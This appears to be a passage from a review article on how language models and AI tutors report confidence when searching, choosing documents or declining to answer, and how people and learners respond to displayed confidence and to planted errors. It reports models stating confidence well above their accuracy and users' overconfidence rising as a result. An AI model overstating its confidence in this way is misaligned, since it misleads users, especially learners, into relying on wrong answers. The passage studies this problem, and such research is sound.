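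| Model | Confidence used | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | Stated | 42.1 / 100 / 0.07 | 15.9 / 99.7 / 0.26 |
| Mistral Small 4 | Discounted | 46.3 / 55.7 / 2.44 | 3.3 / 7.3 / 2.92 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Stated | 70.7 / 99.6 / 0.44 | 45.6 / 91.4 / 1.16 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Discounted | 78.7 / 88.5 / 1.43 | 28.9 / 36.0 / 2.59 |
| Qwen3-235B | Stated | 60.9 / 99.9 / 0.42 | 41.7 / 95.4 / 1.10 |
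| Qwen3-235B | Discounted | 75.9 / 95.0 / 1.40 | 38.8 / 65.3 / 2.14 |

When software used Mistral's stated confidence to decide whether to search, it hardly ever searched. Mistral answered 42.1% of HotpotQA questions correctly this way, but would have answered 83.0% correctly with three searches on every question. The gain would be smaller with a real retriever, because the passages in this test always included some that supported the answer.

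Discounting the models' confidence made the program search more and answer fewer questions. All three models ended up with more right answers on HotpotQA but fewer on MuSiQue. Mistral answered only 7.3% of the MuSiQue questions, and only 45.5% of those answers were right, well below the 70% the threshold was meant to ensure. Chhikara had fitted one correction to both sets of questions, using answers given without passages. Before any search, it cut Mistral's ECE from 0.442 to 0.025. After the third batch, it raised the ECE from 0.154 to 0.230, and it made the other two models' calibration worse as well. By then the passages had made the answers more accurate, but the program was still discounting the models' confidence as if they had seen no passages.

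Even a perfectly calibrated confidence would not settle when to search, because it estimates whether the current answer is right and says nothing about how much a search would help. Let $p$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $p'$ the chance after another search, and $k$ the cost of searching. If the program is going to answer either way, the payoffs $G$ and $L$ from the threshold rule make the search worthwhile when

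$$(p' - p)(G + L) > k$$

Take $G = 1$, $L = 4$ and $k = 0.5$. Raising an answer's confidence from 60% to 65% is worth 0.25, which is less than $k$. Raising it from 75% to 95% is worth 1, which is more. A program that searches again only when confidence is below 70% would run the first search and skip the second. In Chhikara's data, another batch of passages turned a wrong answer into a right one 17.7% of the time and a right answer into a wrong one 3.6% of the time. These averages show that searching helped more often than it hurt, but not which questions it helped.

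Some systems compute confidence from evidence outside the model. *RCL* (2026) describes a system that writes code for a private codebase. It bases its confidence on how the functions in the code call one another and how many unfamiliar names appear, because a model cannot reliably state its confidence about functions it has never seen. The same argument may apply to an AI tutor that works from a teacher's own notes.

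### Picking the document most likely to help

A retriever ranks documents by their similarity to the question, but a lower-ranked document may lead to a better answer. *Reliable Decision-Making via Calibration-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jang, Cho and colleagues, 2024) presents CalibRAG, a system that predicts how likely a user is to reach the right answer with the help of each document. A separately trained predictor makes this prediction before the system writes anything for the user, so it is neither stated by the answering model nor computed from its answer.

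To train the predictor, the researchers retrieved 20 documents for each question. A language model wrote guidance from each document, and another model, playing the user, read the guidance and answered the question ten times. The share of right answers, $b$, became the target for that document. The predictor's output $f$ incurs the loss

$$-\left[\,b\log f + (1-b)\log(1-f)\,\right]$$

which is smallest when $f = b$. If seven of the ten answers were right, for example, the best prediction is 0.7. The training therefore rewards the correct level as well as the correct order.

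When a new question arrives, the system works as follows:

1. It retrieves 20 documents.
2. The predictor scores each one, and the system takes the document with the highest score.
3. If that score is below 0.5, the system rewrites the search query and repeats the first two steps once.
4. The language model writes guidance from the chosen document, and the user receives it with the score as its confidence.

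On HotpotQA, CalibRAG led to right answers 42.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% when GPT-3.5 reordered the documents by relevance. CalibRAG's ECE was 0.106 against 0.248, and its AUROC was 0.72 against 0.61. The ECE comparison is not quite fair, since a relevance score is not meant to be a probability. Models trained to state their confidence as a number or in words are a better comparison. CalibRAG beat these on accuracy, ECE and AUROC, including on medical questions with a retriever it had not been trained with. CalibRAG could reorder the documents, while those models always used the top-ranked one, but CalibRAG was still better calibrated when it did no reordering.

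CalibRAG's results were weaker with an older model, Llama-2-7B. Its ECE on Natural Questions was 0.258, about half the 0.522 of Self-RAG, a method in which the model judges the passages and its own answer. Users would still see a confidence that was off by about 26 points on average.

These tests used Llama-3.1-8B in place of human users. Jang and colleagues represented differences between users by varying the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. They suggest that a low temperature stands for a cautious person and a high one for someone open to exploring. Real users may react to a confidence score quite differently from a model at any temperature.

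If all the scores were too high by the same amount, CalibRAG would still pick the same document. But the user would see an inflated number, and CalibRAG might skip the second search. For example, a document with a true chance of 40% and a score of 60% would pass the 50% threshold.

### Declining to answer

In 2016, Georgia Tech's online master's course on artificial intelligence added an automated teaching assistant to its class forum, an early example of a tutor that declined to answer some questions. *Jill Watson* (Goel and Polepeddi, 2018) describes the program, which handled routine questions, such as whether an assignment had a word limit, using questions and answers from earlier semesters sorted into categories. It assigned each new question to a category, looked up the corresponding answer, and posted it only if its confidence in the category was above 97%. A later paper from the project,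 *AI-Powered Learning* (2020), gives the same threshold. This confidence came from a classifier built with IBM's Watson tools, so it was not a language model's stated confidence.

From January to March 2016 the staff checked each answer before it appeared, and after that the program posted on its own. It answered only a small share of the questions, but Goel and Polepeddi report that its answers were almost always correct or nearly so. Under the threshold rule, 97% makes sense if a wrong answer does about 32 times as much harm as a right one does good, since 0.97/0.03 is about 32. Declining did very little harm here, because human assistants were already answering questions on the forum, so the ratio is less extreme than it may seem. A student working alone at night has no such help, and the 2019 version dealt with part of this problem by pointing students to the closest questions it could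 answer.

If its confidence had been inflated, the first version would have posted wrong answers about deadlines or course rules under a staff member's name. The weeks of human checking were a sensible precaution because they let the staff see how the threshold worked before relying on it.

Later versions search the course documents and use a language model. *Jill Watson* (Taneja, Maiti and colleagues, 2024) describes one that retrieves 20 passages and gives them to ChatGPT five at a time. ChatGPT must answer only from those passages or reply that it doesn't know, in which case the program moves on to the next five. Once it has an answer, the program has ChatGPT check whether the passages imply it, and labels the confidence high if they do and low if they don't. When confidence is low, the first version would have stayed silent, but this one shows the answer with a warning to check it and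 leaves the student to decide whether to rely on it.

The check can catch statements that ChatGPT added on its own, but not errors in the passages themselves. If the retriever finds last year's syllabus, the answer "week 6" follows from it and would get the high label. Taneja and colleagues do give ChatGPT the current date, which may help it notice an old document. They report that their system outperformed both the earlier Jill Watson and OpenAI's own service for building assistants, but this comparison of whole systems is little evidence of how well the two labels separate right answers from wrong ones.

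Software can also check the passages before the model answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call passages sufficient if they contain enough information to answer the question definitively. Passages that contradict each other are insufficient unless there is a way to resolve the contradiction. False passages can be sufficient, because the definition doesn't depend on knowing the right answer. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency correctly on 93% of 115 human-labelled examples.

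The study found that models declined less often when they were given passages. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined every question without passages and 18.6% with them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% without them and 52% with them. When the passages were insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. But declining all of these questions would lose many correct answers, because leading models still got 35–62% of them right, from memory, by guessing, or by filling a small gap in the passages.

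Joren and colleagues therefore combined the sufficiency check with the model's own confidence. For commercial models they used a form of stated confidence, asking for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each. For open models they generated 20 answers and had the model judge repeatedly whether they were right. A smaller model then labelled the passages as sufficient or not. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, turned the two signals into one score:

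$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_0 + w_1 c + w_2 z)}}$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, and $z$ is 1 when the passages are sufficient and 0 otherwise. The weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$ come from answers already marked right or wrong. The system declines when $s$ falls below a threshold.

Combining the sufficiency label with confidence usually led to more accurate answers than using confidence alone, at the same share of questions answered. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Google's open model Gemma 27B when it answered only the questions it was most sure of, and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma got only 18.4% of the questions right, the sufficiency label received a weight of zero, so it added nothing.

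This design works well when the model's stated confidence is consistently too high, because the regression learns from graded answers how often each confidence level is correct. The sufficiency label also lets the correction depend on the retrieved passages, which isn't possible when every confidence score is lowered by the same amount.

### Ranking, level or both

The four uses need different things from the confidence.

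| Use | What has to be right | What an inflated confidence does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an answer | Ranking among answers to the same question | Nothing if all are inflated equally; otherwise a wrong answer may win |
| Searching again | Level at the threshold and ranking across questions, plus an estimate of what a search would add | Skips searches and returns the first answer |
| Picking a document | Ranking among documents; level for the second search and for the user | Picks the same document if all are inflated equally, but skips the second search and misleads the user |
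| Declining | Ranking across questions and level at the threshold | Answers questions it should pass on |

Confidence scores that are too high or too low overall are usually easier to correct than scores that rank answers wrongly. If answers with a stated confidence of 95% are right 80% of the time, and accuracy rises with confidence, a designer who wants 80% accuracy can set the threshold at 95%. But no threshold helps if right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Chhikara's results also show that a threshold chosen for one set of questions, or for answers produced without retrieved passages, may not work in other settings.

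Picking the highest score also favours scores that are too high by chance. Suppose each of 20 documents gives a 50% chance of a right answer, and the predictor's scores are randomly off by up to 10 points in either direction. The scores are right on average, but the highest of the 20 will be close to 60%. A program that then compares this score with a threshold, or shows it to a user, will be overconfident. Designers should therefore measure calibration on the answers the program returns, as Jang and colleagues did, because a test on all the candidates would miss this overconfidence.

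## People shown a confidence score with an answer

A person who sees "85%" beside an answer may accept the answer, check it or ignore the number, whereas software that compares the score with a threshold acts the same way every time. The person may also interpret the number differently from how the designer intended. Several experiments have tested how people respond, but only one used answers from a real search system and none used a tutor, so applying the results to AI tutors is an inference.

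### Early experiments on wording

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people in the United States eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, though the researchers had taken the answers and their links from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing. Half of the answers were wrong. One of these three groups saw no hedges. For the other two, half of the answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me") and impersonal for the other ("It's not clear, but it seems like"). Everyone could also search the web.

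The table gives estimated percentages. For the group without AI, "agreed" is how often people happened to reach the AI's answer on their own.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Did their own web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4 | 74.2 | 92.9 |
| AI, no hedges | 80.9 | 63.9 | 19.1 |
| AI, first-person hedges | 74.8 | 72.8 | 27.0 |
| AI, impersonal hedges | 77.6 | 67.9 | 23.2 |

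First-person hedges lowered people's agreement with the AI by 6 points and raised their accuracy by 9. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects, which may be due to chance. People without the AI did best, mainly because they searched for themselves while the others relied on a system that was wrong half the time.

The gain in accuracy came from questions that the AI had answered wrongly. On those, people who saw no hedges were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without the AI. People in the first-person group were right 52.0% of the time when the wrong answer carried a hedge and 43.6% when it did not. Hedges therefore reduced overreliance but did not remove it. Even when the wrong answer carried no hedge, the first-person group did better than people who never saw hedges, so seeing some hedges may have made people warier of all the answers.

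Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedge gave no clue to whether an answer was right. It helped because wariness pays when half of the answers are wrong. In the first-person group, a hedge raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If the AI is right a share $a$ of the time, the average effect in points is

$$8.4(1-a) - 3.0a = 8.4 - 11.4a$$

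This is positive only when $a$ is below about 0.74, or about 0.57 for impersonal hedges. Both limits are rough because they rest on small differences in an exploratory analysis. They suggest that once a system is usually right, hedges unrelated to whether the answer is correct do more harm than good, including when a tutor hedges every answer.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, studied the certainty that readers infer from prose. They showed 240 people a model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with the model's explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. Each person judged 40 answers from either GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM2, neither of which used retrieval. The researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure of, so GPT-3.5 was right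 only 55% of the time and PaLM2 only 50%.

Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations, without a percentage, tended to overestimate how often the models were right. When the models instead wrote explanations whose wording matched the probability they assigned to the chosen option, readers' estimates moved closer to that probability. A model's token probabilities can therefore help readers who never see them, if the explanation's wording reflects them.

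*Rel-A.I.* (2024) found that how much people relied on a model depended on the subject of the question and how competent the model seemed, as well as on the words it used to express confidence. The same hedge may therefore affect reliance differently in a mathematics tutor than in a medical search engine.

Later studies examine how people interpret a confidence score, test what happens when the score does or doesn't match the answer's correctness, and separate the effect of the score from that of the answer.

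### What people think a percentage means

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) combined interviews, a survey and an experiment. In the interviews, eight Americans aged 16 to 29 looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine, with a confidence score below the answer. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, and most preferred a percentage to a label such as "high". But they disagreed about what the percentage measured, and several changed their minds about it during the interview.

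The table lists four of the meanings they gave, applied to a score of 85%.

| What the reader thinks 85% means | What the reader would then expect |
|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is right | About 15 such answers in 100 are wrong |
| The share of the answer that is right | Every such answer contains some errors |
| How closely the answer matches its source | Most of the answer is in the source, which may itself be wrong |
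| The system has already checked the answer | No further checking is needed |

Calibration tests assume the first meaning. A reader who takes the score in the second sense would look for an incorrect part in an answer that may be entirely right. One who takes it in the fourth sense would check too little, even if the score were perfectly calibrated.

The third meaning causes particular problems with retrieval. The high and low labels in the later version of Jill Watson measure how well an answer matches its source, but a student may take "high" to mean "probably right" and trust an answer copied accurately from an outdated page.

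Discounting a score also assumes that readers take it as the probability that the answer is right. If a designer discounts 85% to an accurate 60%, a reader who takes 60% as the share of the answer that is right will still expect 40% of every answer to be wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest explaining what the score represents and how the system calculated it.

Hedges can be ambiguous too. Of the 186 people who saw hedges in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, 102 thought the system had been unable to answer properly, for example because its sources conflicted. A few thought the hedges were meant to avoid liability or make the system seem human. People who dismiss a hedge as a legal precaution have less reason to check the answer.

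In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice, and 59% said the same for everyday questions such as recipes. The most common ways of checking an answer were looking the matter up online and reviewing the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common. Many users will therefore see a stated confidence only if the designer displays it.

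### Ratings of a single answer

In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 5,151 American chatbot users each looked at one screenshot of a conversation on a phone for at least 30 seconds. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The answer was either right or badly wrong. The wrong answer for the plant was to water it every day, the one for the block was force multiplied by mass instead of divided by it, and the one for labetalol was a starting dose five times too high.

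The screenshots came in six versions:

- no indicator
- a label below the answer, "high" or "low" confidence
- the same information in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of sources
- icons of sources together with wording that sounded sure or unsure, such as a remark that plant experts agree

The researchers wrote the answers and assigned the confidence themselves, so the experiment involved no actual retrieval, even in the versions with source icons.

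People first rated the answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. Among those who saw any form of confidence, answers shown with high confidence averaged 3.77 and those shown with low confidence averaged 3.62. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. The displayed confidence therefore influenced ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. Both effects were small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation.

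The form of the indicator mattered even less. No two versions differed reliably in perceived accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. Labels and source icons scored slightly higher on trust than percentages, although most interviewees had preferred percentages. Percentages may have scored lower because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence", but the experiment did not test this.

Warren and colleagues found that people rated medical answers as less accurate overall, but the effect of high rather than low confidence on perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between topics. Their tests therefore do not clearly support their suggestion that confidence indicators worked less well on medical questions.

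The researchers then told everyone whether the answer was right and asked for new ratings of trust and overall impression. The type of indicator no longer made a detectable difference, but trust in right and wrong answers now differed by almost two standard deviations. This result is limited evidence against confidence scores, because a score is useful mainly to someone who does not yet know whether the answer is right. It also comes from a single answer, so it does not show what people would learn from repeated feedback.

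The displayed confidence did affect how people's trust ratings changed after they learned the truth. Ratings fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. The drop may have been larger in the first group partly because high confidence had raised their initial ratings. Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious indicators may be preferable, noting that a confident wrong answer reduced trust more than an unsure right one. But most of that difference must come from whether the answer was right, since people gain trust when it is. The case for cautious indicators also looks weaker when people have to use the answer.

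### Decisions that follow the label

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 adults to solve 20 logic puzzles with five options each. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could then change their own answer. The "AI" was scripted to answer ten of the puzzles correctly. In an earlier pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26%, so many had good reason to take advice. The experiment used no retrieval.

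In this study, a confidence label is calibrated if it is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it is high on a wrong answer or low on a right one. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated labels, and five had medium-confidence labels. The table compares the first two sets, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Calibrated labels | Miscalibrated labels |
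|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy from people's own first answer | +20 points (18 to 23) | +2 points (0 to 4) |
| Odds ratio for adopting a wrong answer rather than keeping a right one | 0.14 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.46 (0.34 to 0.62) |
| Odds ratio for keeping a wrong answer rather than adopting a right one | 0.54 (0.45 to 0.66) | 6.29 (4.98 to 7.95) |

In the last two rows, a value below 1 means people made the better choice more often than the worse one. When the AI was wrong but sounded sure, people who had started with the right answer still usually kept it, though less often than when the AI sounded unsure. When the AI was right but sounded unsure, most people who had started with a wrong answer kept it. A low confidence label on a right answer may reduce trust in the system only a little, but here it kept people from getting help they needed.

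This study uses "calibrated" in an unusual way, applying it to one answer at a time. The 18-point difference is between a calibrated set, where confidence ranks the answers perfectly (AUROC 1), and a miscalibrated set, where the ranking is completely reversed (AUROC 0). The study did not separately test an ordinary overconfident model, which states high confidence for right and wrong answers alike. The results suggest that people would follow such a model whether it was right or wrong, and gain or lose depending on how often it was right.

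Over the whole experiment, the labels were almost uninformative. Of the 15 that were high or low, eight pointed in the right direction and seven in the wrong one, yet people kept giving them weight. Ratings of the advice's usefulness also depended more on how confident the AI sounded than on whether its confidence was justified. On a four-point scale, people rated high-confidence advice 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, while advice with calibrated labels averaged 2.21 and advice with miscalibrated labels 2.09.

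The study's calibrated and miscalibrated sets used different puzzles in a fixed order, so differences in difficulty may account for part of the result, as Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge. Everyone also saw a confidence label on every answer, so the experiment cannot show whether displaying confidence is better than leaving it out.

### More confidence than accuracy

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 1,161 people, who each answered ten yes-or-no questions and stated how likely they were to be right. The questions combined facts from Wikidata, a public database, so that answering took some reasoning. People could then revise both their answers and their confidence. One group revised without help, another saw only a model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's stated confidence. The model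 was GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or Llama 3.1, in each case without retrieval. A bonus scheme rewarded people for stating their true confidence.

The table gives percentages before and after the revision. The last column is average confidence minus accuracy, in points.

| What people saw | Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 64.8 → 65.2 | 68.1 → 69.2 | 3.3 → 4.0 |
| Model's answer | 63.0 → 69.0 | 66.7 → 77.7 | 3.7 → 8.7 |
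| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4 → 69.9 | 68.5 → 84.5 | 6.1 → 14.6 |

Seeing the model's answer and confidence raised people's accuracy by 7.5 points and their own confidence by 16 points. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the answer. After adjusting for changes in the group without help, accuracy rose by 5.6 points with the answer alone and by 7.1 points with the answer and confidence, a difference that could be due to chance. Overconfidence rose by 4.2 points with the answer alone and by 7.6 points with both, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.011).

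People partly discounted the model's confidence. On this pool of questions, the three models averaged about 70% accuracy and 92% stated confidence. People who saw a model's answer and confidence score ended with 70% accuracy and 84.5% confidence, so they were about as accurate as the models but somewhat less overconfident. The discount was still too small, because their average confidence would now pass an 80% threshold for acting on an answer, although their accuracy would not.

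The model's stated confidence did help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Answers with a stated confidence above 90% were right nearly 80% of the time, while the rest, including those at 80% to 90%, were right about half the time, no better than guessing. When the model stated a confidence between 80% and 90%, seeing its answer did not make people more accurate but raised their overconfidence by 13 points, or 16 if they also saw the confidence score.

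Seeing the model's answer and confidence affected people most when they were unsure of their first answer. In the half of cases where people's own confidence was lower, accuracy rose by 11.9 points and overconfidence by 14.1. Where people were already confident, neither changed much. The estimated effects were worst when both the person and the model were relatively unsure, with accuracy falling by about 2.5 points and overconfidence rising by about 23. A learner using a tutor may often be in this position, because the topics she finds hard can be hard for the model too. In this experiment, people and models were mostly unsure about different questions, which limited the overall harm.

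The group that saw the model's confidence also began to answer faster in the first stage, before any help appeared. It was not faster on the first question. People may have put less effort into their own answers once they expected to see the model's answer and confidence, although the experiment did not measure effort directly.

People can end up worse off even when their answers become more accurate. Sun and colleagues consider someone who invests time or money based on how likely she thinks she is to be right. If her confidence rises faster than her accuracy, she may lose more by investing too much than she gains from better answers. For instance, a student who is wrongly sure of her answers may stop revising too soon.

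### Why some effects are small and others large

In one experiment, displayed confidence changed ratings by 0.15 points on a five-point scale. In another, the gain in accuracy was ten times as large with one kind of label as with the other. Much of the difference between these results comes from how the experiments were designed.

| Study | Task | What depended on it | Outcome | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
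| Kim and colleagues | Eight medical questions, with web search allowed | Nothing beyond a fixed payment | Final answers | Random hedges with no hedges |
| Fregosi and colleagues | Twenty hard puzzles | Solving the puzzle | Change from first answer | Labels that fit the truth with labels that contradict it |
| Sun and colleagues | Ten reasoning questions | A bonus | Change in answer and own confidence | Answer and confidence with answer alone |
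| Warren and colleagues | Rating one screenshot | Nothing | Perceived accuracy and trust | High with low confidence, and six displays |

A small change in users' average rating of an answer can change many of their decisions to accept it or none, depending on how many users are close to their threshold for accepting answers. Suppose a user accepts answers that she thinks are at least 80% likely to be right. A confidence label that lowers her estimate from 82% to 78% makes her reject the answer. A user with the same threshold whose estimate falls from 60% to 56% would reject the answer with or without the label.

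The tasks also gave people different reasons to pay attention. The screenshot experiment used a medical question, which is a high-stakes topic, but participants were not going to take the drug or even answer the question. They hardly distinguished a correct dose from one five times too high, which suggests that many were not trying to work out the answer. The puzzle solvers had committed to an answer and then had to decide whether to change it. They had little idea of the solution, so they had few clues besides the label.

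The size of the effect probably depends most on what is being compared. The puzzle study found a large effect when it compared perfectly informative labels with perfectly misleading ones. Decisions changed much less when researchers compared answers with and without an expression of confidence. First-person hedges lowered agreement by 6 points, and adding a percentage raised accuracy by 1.5 points, which could be chance. Adding a score may therefore improve people's decisions only slightly on average, but how well the score matches the truth affects them a great deal. Calibration and separation deserve more of a designer's effort than the choice between a label, a bubble and a percentage.

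These experiments give little idea of how people behave over weeks of ordinary use. The decision studies are the better guide to reliance, because they recorded what people did with the answers. But the AI systems in those studies were right half the time, or about 70% of the time in the study by Sun and colleagues. Current models are right more often on many everyday questions, so users may have fewer reasons to look at the score.

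### Sources as an alternative

A designer can also display the sources of an answer so that users can check it. In the interviews by Warren and colleagues, people described sources as proof, and some wanted them alongside the confidence score to see what the score was based on. A source can show details that a percentage cannot, such as the date of a syllabus or the exact words of a rule.

But many people never open the sources. The search-engine experiment by Kim and colleagues recorded a click on at least one link in 31% to 35% of cases, yet people reported in 64% to 72% of cases that they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. Using a statistical model that allows for differences between people and questions, the researchers estimated a click rate of only 3% to 7%, which suggests that some people clicked often and most hardly ever did. One participant explained that it was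 enough for a link's title to agree with the answer.

The interviewees said they did not open sources because it takes time. People in a hurry ask a chatbot to avoid reading several pages, and checking the sources means reading them after all. Some interviewees had also found links that led to fake or missing websites, so they might open a source and learn nothing.

Sources can make an answer more persuasive even when people don't open them. In the screenshot experiment, source icons made a better overall impression than percentages or confidence bubbles, although participants couldn't click the icons, which appeared beside both right and wrong answers. Warren and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment in which sources made people more confident in their answers. Those who checked the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, but some overreliance remained.

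The interviewees preferred a dropdown within the conversation that showed sources with the relevant excerpt over a separate pop-up. Warren and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which built-in evidence of this kind increased people's engagement with sources. An excerpt takes seconds to read and can reveal that the system has misread a page or added a claim that isn't in the source.

Like Jill Watson's check, an excerpt cannot reveal an error in the passage it comes from, and a user who reads it may become more certain that the error is true. She would need a second, independent source to catch it. A system could offer one by showing passages that contradict its answer as well as those that support it.

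## Learners using a chatbot that gives wrong answers

A learner who relies on a tutor's wrong answer may remember it and build on it, whereas a wrong answer from a search engine leads to one bad decision. The main studies of learners varied whether the tutor was right but did not vary its stated confidence, so they show how learners respond to answers that sound certain, not how they respond to different levels of stated confidence.

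### Planted errors in a statistics lesson

For *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) built a chatbot for introductory statistics and put it in an online lesson like those on Coursera. They programmed it to make specific factual errors about the lesson's topic. The 177 participants, who included college students and other adults, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help. They could also check its answers in an online textbook or with a search engine.

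*Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (Stevens News, 2025) describes a study in which every chatbot response had a button under it for reporting a problem, and the researchers paid a small bonus to encourage reports. Learners still had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error. Learners who encountered errors averaged 25% to 30% on the practice problems, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

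Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them, so the 15% figure may underestimate how many they noticed. Learners could use the chatbot while solving the problems that measured accuracy, so part of the gap may be the immediate effect of using a wrong fact in a calculation, which may not last. The study was also quasi-experimental, so its comparisons were less well controlled than those in a fully randomised trial. Li and colleagues conclude that undetected errors harmed both learning and self-efficacy, which is a person's belief in their own ability.

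People with less experience of chatbots and non-native English speakers were less likely to report the chatbot's errors. Women and people who knew less statistics had larger drops in practice accuracy. These groups differ because a learner can miss an error and still solve the problem using what she already knows.

Learners who trusted the chatbot less reported its errors correctly more often. This correlation does not show whether wary learners check more or finding an error makes learners wary. In a follow-up study, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) name overtrust and cognitive overload as reasons learners miss errors. The study tests, among other things, a chatbot that hedges.

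### Wrong feedback compared with no feedback

In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups, each of which worked on twelve mathematics problems. One group received no feedback. The other three received feedback from a language model, with errors in none, half or all of the texts, depending on the group. The researchers measured learning as the change in score between identical tests taken before and after the lesson.

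| Feedback with errors | Learning gain against no feedback | Confusion and time spent against no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| None | Higher | No reliable difference |
| Half | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| All | Higher | Higher |

Learners whose feedback was always wrong learned more than those who had no feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that these learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and thought harder about it. Learners did rate the feedback as less accurate when more of it was wrong. Nagashima and colleagues (2026) point to earlier research on worked examples that contain mistakes, which found that wrong information does not always harm learning. In such exercises, however, the teacher usually tells learners there is a mistake to find.

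The result for the group with errors in half of its feedback is harder to explain. Each group had only about 63 learners, so the lack of a reliable gain may be due to chance. Another possible explanation, which the study did not test, is that learners whose feedback was always wrong soon gave up on it and worked the problems out themselves, while those with mixed feedback could not tell which half to ignore. A real AI tutor also gives a mix of right and wrong answers, but it makes far fewer errors.

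These results are compatible with those from the statistics lesson because the two studies use different baselines. Li and colleagues compared a chatbot that made errors with one that made none, while Steinbach and colleagues compared wrong feedback with no feedback. Wrong feedback could be better than none and still much worse than correct feedback. The mathematics learners also had a narrower task. They received comments on set problems, and a comment with an error may still contain some correct steps.

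### Students who copy, check or correct

In the third study, the chatbot's errors arose naturally. In *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026) taught 318 university students either Python programming or game theory, the mathematics of strategic decisions. They randomly gave two-thirds of the students access to OpenAI's GPT-4o while they studied, completed an assignment and reviewed the material. Everyone then took an exam without it.

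GPT-4o answered nearly all the Python questions correctly. In game theory, it did well on easy questions, much worse on medium ones, and in between on hard ones. The paper describes one student who had the right answer to a game theory problem and changed it to a wrong one that GPT-4o had suggested. Another student copied a wrong answer. These two cases do not show how often this happened.

The records of all the game theory students give a better idea of how well they caught errors. Students were worst at telling GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones on medium and hard questions, where they most needed to. They corrected its wrong answers much less often on these questions than on easy ones, and they left more of its correct answers unused. Even on easy questions, most corrections matched a right answer that GPT-4o gave later. Students seldom corrected it on their own, and almost never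 on hard questions.

Yi and colleagues sorted the 158 game theory students with access to GPT-4o by how they mainly used it. They classed 24 as correcting its errors and 47 as copying its answers with little reasoning of their own. The share of students who took an answer without really attempting the question rose from about a third on the first problem to more than 80% on the last. The assignment lasted only 20 minutes and students felt short of time, so haste probably explains some of the copying.

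Students who copied GPT-4o's answers got better marks on the assignment than students without it, but did little or no better in the exam, so their assignment marks were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Those who tried the problem first, checked the answer or corrected it scored higher in the exam. This comparison is observational, and these students may have been stronger to begin with.

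### Why learners are worse placed than experts

An expert can compare an answer with what she knows, but a learner often can't, because she is still learning what she would need to know to spot the error. This explanation is an inference. It fits some of these studies' results, but none of the studies gave the same wrong answers to both experts and beginners.

The most direct support comes from Steinbach and colleagues, who found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising wrong feedback. Among game theory students, each step up a three-level scale of prior knowledge went with a 16-point higher chance of trying a problem first, checking the answer or correcting it. In the statistics lesson, some learners checked the chatbot only when it contradicted what they already believed, and others assumed it knew better than them. But that study supports the explanation less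 firmly, because prior knowledge was linked to how much learners' accuracy fell, not to how often they reported errors.

Checking only when something seems wrong works well for an expert. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong, $d$ the chance that a wrong answer strikes the reader as wrong, and $f$ the chance that a right one does. If nothing seems wrong, the chance that the answer is wrong anyway is

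$$\frac{e(1-d)}{e(1-d) + (1-e)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong and that 5% of right answers seem wrong. If an expert notices 90% of errors, an answer that seems right to her has only a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so she can trust it much more. If a learner notices 15% of errors, the rate at which people reported them in the statistics lesson, an answer that seems right to her still has a 9% chance of being wrong, so she has almost no more reason to trust it than before.

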